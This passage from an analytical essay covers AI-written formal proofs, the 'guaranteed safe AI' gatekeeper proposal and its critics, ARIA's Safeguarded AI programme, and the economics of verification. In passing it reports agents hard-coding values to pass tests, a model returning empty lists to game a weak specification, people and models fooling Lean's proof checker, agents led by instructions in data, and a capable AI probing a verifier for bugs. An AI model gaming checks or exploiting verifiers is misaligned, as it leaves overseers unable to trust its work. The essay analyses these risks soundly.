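Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning first affects an agent's ability to do its job, though he expects writing the plan as code to help. Planning first seems a poor fit for some tasks. If a user tells an agent to do whatever her manager asked for in the latest email, the agent can't write a useful plan until it has read the email, and then it is again following instructions in data.

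Microsoft Research is working on a more flexible check. Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen* describes a framework that verifies an agent's reasoning as it happens, which could steer the agent before it makes an irreversible tool call.

Two systems described earlier give an idea of how much code a strict proof requirement would block. Astrogator rejected 17% of correct programs, and Vempaty and colleagues' system fully verified only 52% of its attempts on one set of Rust problems and 22% on the other.

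So a team that requires proofs will reject a lot of code, including some that works. It will reject less as models improve, judging by how quickly proof scores have risen. Meanwhile, the team will be tempted to accept urgent changes without a proof. If it does, it needs to keep the unproved code separate from the proved code, because most of the bugs in Cryspen's libraries and the distributed systems were in unproved code.

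### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers would extend the proof requirement from software to anything a powerful AI system might do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes combining proof-carrying code with hardware that enforces the requirement. Chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. Drones, robots and laboratory machines would act only after secure hardware had checked that the action met a formal specification.

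Tegmark and Omohundro apply their proposal to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. The design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful proved programs won't be neural networks, which are too messy to verify, but ordinary code based on algorithms that neural networks helped to discover.

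Their central argument is that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. It's true that no system can prove a false statement, but a very capable one could look for bugs in the checker or for harmful actions that the specification permits. They acknowledge that specifications are hard, and suggest starting with clearer goals, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials.

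Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, make a more flexible proposal. A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

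An ordinary proof about a program relates its outputs to its inputs, so it doesn't need a world model. But whether a steering command is harmful depends on the car, the road and the people nearby, so a proof that it won't injure anyone has to include a model of them.

The guarantee can be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.9%. The proof is just as valid if ε is one in a thousand, but the bound is then only 37%, so the guarantee depends on ε, which is the hard part to determine.

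### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that requiring proofs for AI-written code cannot guard against the threats that matter most, because proofs apply to symbols and the physical world has no complete set of symbolic rules.

Dickson's best example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

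Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting whether an unfamiliar virus would harm people would require simulating the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A full-body simulation would also need accurate starting data, and scanning a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

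A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that nobody needs to make the claim he attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. That requires comparing an order with a list, which is a problem about symbols and doesn't involve simulating bodies. The commenter is right about known pathogens, but the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario use AI to design a virus, and a new virus may not resemble anything on the list.

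Martinez Suñe also points out that Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications with probabilities, whereas Dickson describes the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dickson accepts that engineers' models give useful estimates but says these aren't guarantees.

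An estimate that good would be valuable. But bridge engineers can check their estimates against the record of thousands of bridges, and they don't face an adversary looking for errors in their models. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that testing is inadequate against an intelligent adversary. Such an adversary can also search for situations in which the world model is wrong, so an ε measured in normal use might be far too low.

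They also have a general answer to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker has to find only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that could happen. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

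Their other, stronger answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a range of possible behaviour for each person, and that the proof cover all of it. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Nora Ammann, another co-author, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* as suited to AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model lets people react to a message in any way, hardly any message is provably safe, but someone has to justify leaving any reactions out.

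The two sides agree more about software than the tone of the debate suggests. One commenter calls the claims about useful over-approximations "risible", but another thinks the plan to improve software security is worth saving. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety, partly because AI restricted to building such software couldn't compete with general-purpose systems.

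### What became of the research programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the position paper. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy grids. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's proposed actions.

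ARIA has since changed the plan. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI models. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to software tools for modelling and proof.

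Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't constrain a model that anyone can download and run without it.

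ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now communicate over the internet. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter. ARIA expects its current call to fund only a few projects, and its programme ends in late 2027.

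ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of a gatekeeper, not to the difficulty of modelling the world, though critics could read it as a concession. Its longer-term list still includes medical devices, power grids and climate models, but for now the money is going to the part of the plan that even sceptics supported. Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the position paper, are involved in verifying software too, through Signal Shot and &Truth.

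## Is proof worth its cost when AI writes the code?

Kleppmann's essay of December 2025 predicts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann gives three reasons:

- AI is about to make proofs far cheaper.
- People need a way to trust AI-written code without reviewing it themselves.
- A proof checker is exact, which makes up for the unreliability of the model that wrote the code.

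He imagines developers almost never looking at AI-written code, just as they now almost never look at a compiler's machine code. He expects the last obstacle to be cultural, because engineers will have to notice that the methods have become practical.

De Moura made a similar case in February 2026 in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, with more emphasis on the danger of doing nothing. He argues that the slowness of writing code by hand forced people to think about design, and that now AI has removed it, writing specifications should serve that purpose. He also thinks proofs could speed up delivery, for instance by cutting the certification of medical devices from years to weeks, though he gives no example of a regulator agreeing to this.

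De Moura has a stake in the outcome because he created Lean. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) lists him as a vice president at AWS and chief architect of the Lean FRO. He himself warns of a conflict of interest when one vendor supplies both the AI and the verification.

### Have proofs become cheap?

Proof costs have fallen for small components with a specification. CryptoProver's $467 run is one example, and Anthropic's work with the company Theorem is a much larger one. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof covering 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, and that a typical proof was 600,000 lines long. When Claude found a bug, it also repaired the code and proved the new version.

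The specifications for that project took very little work, because they came from existing fuzz tests. The theorems apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. The cost of proof is probably not yet negligible, since Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to lower it considerably.

### Can people keep up with the code?

The usual evidence for the second premise is the volume of AI-written code. De Moura cites reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generates 25 to 30% of their new code. The share has probably risen since he wrote. But it can include short completions that a programmer read before accepting, so it doesn't measure how much code goes unreviewed.

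Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour. Reviewing the compiler once would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, and cost $50,000, more than twice what it cost to write.

Human reviewers also miss bugs when they have plenty of time. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL cryptographic library that exposed private data from secure websites, went unnoticed through two years of code review.

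Evidence on defect rates is weaker. De Moura writes that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests and that larger models are not much better. Without a score for human programmers on the same tests, this figure doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people do. It also predates most 2026 models. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon study from January, which found that AI tools can speed up development but also lower code quality, which can slow projects down later.

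There is little evidence on how much time people spend reviewing AI-written code. Antithesis (2026) claims that AI can write code in seconds that takes days or weeks to review and test, but it gives no measurements and sells a product that addresses the problem.

Like proof, review by another AI system can substitute for human review. Anthropic tested this on 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks a rule it should follow. In the test, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model received the faulty source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. It got credit for a bug if any input made the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one. In some trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program should follow.

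| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof, not checked by machine | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which uses a solver to find inputs that reach a given path | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the solver's engine confirmed 2 |

Stating the rule nearly doubled the reviewer's score, so a written specification can be valuable even if nobody proves the code correct. But the test exaggerates this benefit because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the program broke. A reviewer with a full specification would have to check the code against all of its rules.

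Attempting a machine-checked proof may expose bugs that review misses. In *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), Category Labs claims that leading models often overlooked bugs in blockchain software during ordinary review, then found them while trying to write Rocq proofs. This is one company's experience, and in Anthropic's test the informal proofs did slightly worse than review when the model had only the code.

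### Does the checker make up for the model?

The third premise is the soundest of the three, but both essays overstate it. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small, verified program that is virtually impossible to fool. Lean's kernel is not fully verified, and in 2026 people and AI models fooled it. These were rare, deliberate attacks, so the premise still holds for agents that make honest mistakes.

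De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", and contrasts it with the C compiler, where agents hard-coded values to pass particular tests. Hard-coded values can't satisfy a theorem about every input, but a model can game a weak specification just as it games a weak test suite. The model that returned an empty list for every sorting problem did this. The checker catches errors in the code and the proof, but not in the specification.

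### A break-even rule

Let S be the cost of writing and reviewing the specification, P the cost of the proof, and M the cost of maintaining both. Let B be the expected loss from the bugs that testing and review would leave in the program, and f the fraction of that loss that the proof would prevent. The proof is worth buying if

S + P + M < f × B.

B excludes bugs that testing would catch, because tests can find those more cheaply than proofs can. The fraction f is less than 1 because some of the remaining bugs will be in the specification, the trusted base or the unverified code. De Moura cites an estimate that poor software costs the US economy $2.41 trillion a year, but national totals like this don't help us estimate B because nobody knows how much of the loss proofs would prevent.

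The table applies the rule over five years to a cryptographic library and to an internal web tool for expense claims. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Library, proof by specialists | Library, proof by AI | Web tool, proof by specialists | Web tool, proof by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (S) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Proof (P) | $1,500,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
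| Maintenance (M) | $400,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Total cost | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 | $49,000 |
| Loss prevented (f × B) | $600,000 | $600,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worth buying? | No | Yes | No | No |

For the library, we assume a 10% chance that an attacker exploits a flaw that testing missed, at a cost of $10 million, so B is $1 million. The proof would prevent 60% of this. To justify the proof, the chance of such an attack would have to be above 33% with specialists, but only a little above 3% with AI. A flaw in a major browser's library could cause far more than $10 million in damage, so even a proof by specialists could be worth its cost there.

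For the web tool, B is $25,000, and the proof would prevent 40% of it, or $10,000. AI cuts the cost of the proof by 98%, but verification still isn't worth its cost. Even if the proof were free, the specification and its maintenance would cost $45,000, because nobody has written down how the tool should treat every kind of claim and the finance department keeps changing the rules.

A narrower proof might still be worthwhile. Suppose the company specifies only that employees can see their own claims and those of people they manage. If specifying, proving and maintaining this one rule costs $3,000 and prevents $4,000 of expected losses, the proof is worth its cost. So if proofs become cheap, developers may prove a few simple rules about ordinary software long before anyone writes complete specifications for it.

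### What happens when AI finds vulnerabilities cheaply?

Attackers can use AI to look for bugs too. Anthropic argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough and that proof has to take over. According to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, researchers recently used AI to find critical bugs in PHP, which led to a worldwide rush to install the fixes.

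Better attackers raise B in the break-even rule. If AI raised the chance of a successful attack on the library from 10% to 30%, the proof would prevent $1.8 million of losses instead of $600,000.

But defenders can run the same models first. The agents in Anthropic's benchmark also found 316 bugs outside the test set, and the maintainers had already fixed or known of 189 of them. If AI review let the library's developers cut the total risk of an attack by 80% before an attacker arrived, from 30% to 6%, the proof would prevent $360,000 in expected losses, still more than its $200,000 cost. If review cut the risk by 90%, the proof would prevent only $180,000, less than it costs. Cheap bug-finding can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for proof, depending on how thoroughly defenders use it.

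An AI review also gives less protection once better models can find the bugs it missed. In the trials with source code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these finds came from memory, because the newest models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. But even among the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found 0, 1 and 5 respectively. A team that cleared its code with last year's best model may therefore be exposed to attackers using this year's. Better models don't weaken a valid proof, because no attacker can find an input that violates a true theorem, though they can look for weaknesses in whatever the theorem leaves out.

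### How proof compares with its rivals

A team that wants fewer bugs has several cheaper options.

| Method | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Prevents most memory errors without a specification | Wrong answers |
| Fuzzing | Finds crashes with little preparation | Rare paths and most wrong answers |
| Property-based testing | Tries a stated rule on many generated inputs | Inputs the generator doesn't produce |
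| Deterministic simulation | Tests a whole system under faults and odd timing, and can replay any failure | Combinations the simulator doesn't reach |
| Proof | Covers every input for the stated rules | Anything outside the rules or the proof's assumptions |

Adopting a memory-safe language is probably the best first step. Rewriting a C library in Rust removes most of the memory errors that a proof of memory safety would rule out, and AI has made such rewrites cheaper. The remaining bugs can be serious. Eight of the 21 bugs in Anthropic's benchmark were in image-png, which is written in Rust.

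Fuzzing works better than random guessing because modern fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reached somewhere new. Even so, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that Anthropic's 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source code, and that the attempt to prove them safe still uncovered bugs. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers rely on running huge numbers of quick tests, so they seldom try anything that large. Fuzzing's poor score in the 21-bug test is weaker evidence against it, because logic bugs often produce a wrong answer without a crash.

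**Property-based testing** is the method closest to proof. In Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), Will Wilson, chief executive of Antithesis, gives the example of a data structure in which inserting N items and then removing M of them should leave N − M. The tester writes the rule once, and the tool generates as many cases as time allows. A rule like this is already a specification, so a team that has written it has done part of the work in S. Moving from the test to a proof then mainly adds P, the part that AI has reduced most. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model also helps with testing, as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests, even before anyone has proved anything about it.

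**Deterministic simulation** suits large systems that nobody knows how to specify completely. The simulator controls the clock, the network and the order in which parts of the program run, and injects faults such as a failed disk. Because it controls all the timing, it can repeat a failing run exactly. In *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference*, a MongoDB engineer describes a database bug that had appeared only once in tens of thousands of hours of stress testing. Antithesis's simulator found it and similar bugs reliably in about 24 hours.

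Wilson is also the source of the claim in Inc. Russia that Antithesis found more faults by testing after costly verification, and his company stands to gain from it. Lazarus (2026), in *Startup Antithesis turns years of real-world chaos into hours of simulated mayhem*, reports that the company has about 40 clients and raised $105 million in a round led by one of them, the trading firm Jane Street.

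The claim is still believable, because a simulator runs the libraries, the runtime and the connecting code along with the proved part, and the study of three verified distributed systems found most of its bugs in such connecting code. But the claim doesn't show that the proofs were a waste of money. That depends on what they covered, how many bugs they had already prevented, and whether any of the new bugs were in the proved code.

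Wilson's broader position is more moderate. He argues that no single technique can find all the bugs in all programs, so engineers should "throw everything at the wall and see what sticks". The mathematical result behind this concerns methods that must work on every program, so it doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct. Wilson's advice still makes sense as a way to spend a testing budget.

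### Which old obstacles remain?

AI has changed some of the reasons teams avoided verification much more than others.

| Obstacle | Effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labour of writing proofs | Mostly removed for small components | Agents write the steps and retry after errors |
| Shortage of specialists | Eased | People still choose the method for hard proofs and review specifications |
| Proof maintenance | Eased | Agents can repair proofs, but people must decide how the specification should change |
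| Late and uncertain benefits | Eased | A proof attempt can expose bugs within hours |
| Missing specifications | Slightly eased | A model can draft one, but someone has to confirm it |
| Not knowing what a proof covers | Left, and perhaps worse | Agents produce far more theorems than anyone reads |
| Developers don't pay for users' losses | Left | This depends on law and contracts |
| Cheaper alternatives | Left | AI improves testing and review as well |

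Getting the benefits of a proof sooner may matter as much as the lower cost. Galois lost clients partly because those benefits came so late, whereas an agent attempting a proof may find a real bug on the first afternoon.

Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, doubts that better tools will be enough to verify every kind of software. He told The Indian Express that "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct". A social network, for example, has to handle whatever millions of users do. This problem long predates AI, and it explains better than culture does why a team might still decline a nearly free proof.

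### Who is paying for proofs?

Most of the AI-written proofs about code in real use concern cryptography, where a flaw can be extremely expensive and a published standard keeps S low. Blockchains are another natural market, because a bug can let a thief take money directly. Besides Category Labs' work, the Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes a project to verify new cryptographic components meant to protect the Ethereum network from quantum computers. The break-even rule predicts these buyers. Well-documented cases from ordinary business software are still missing.

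De Moura cites more than 200,000 installations of Lean's programming environment and over 8,000 GitHub repositories with Lean code. Many Lean users are mathematicians, so the figures don't measure how many companies verify software. Anthropic's 123 libraries aren't evidence of demand either, since researchers chose to verify them and the maintainers didn't have to pay.

Investors expect demand to grow. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, when it had about 20 employees. Harmonic raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Axios, *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*, 2026). &Truth raised $70 million but disclosed neither its investors nor its valuation (Kim, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, 2026). Sequent, a London company whose tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules, raised $2.2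 million (Dina, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, 2026).

This money reflects what investors hope for, but it doesn't show that proofs are worth their cost. Axiom and Harmonic both began by solving mathematics problems, so part of their value may come from that work. Investors are also funding better testing. They put $105 million into Antithesis in a single round, which is more than &Truth has raised.
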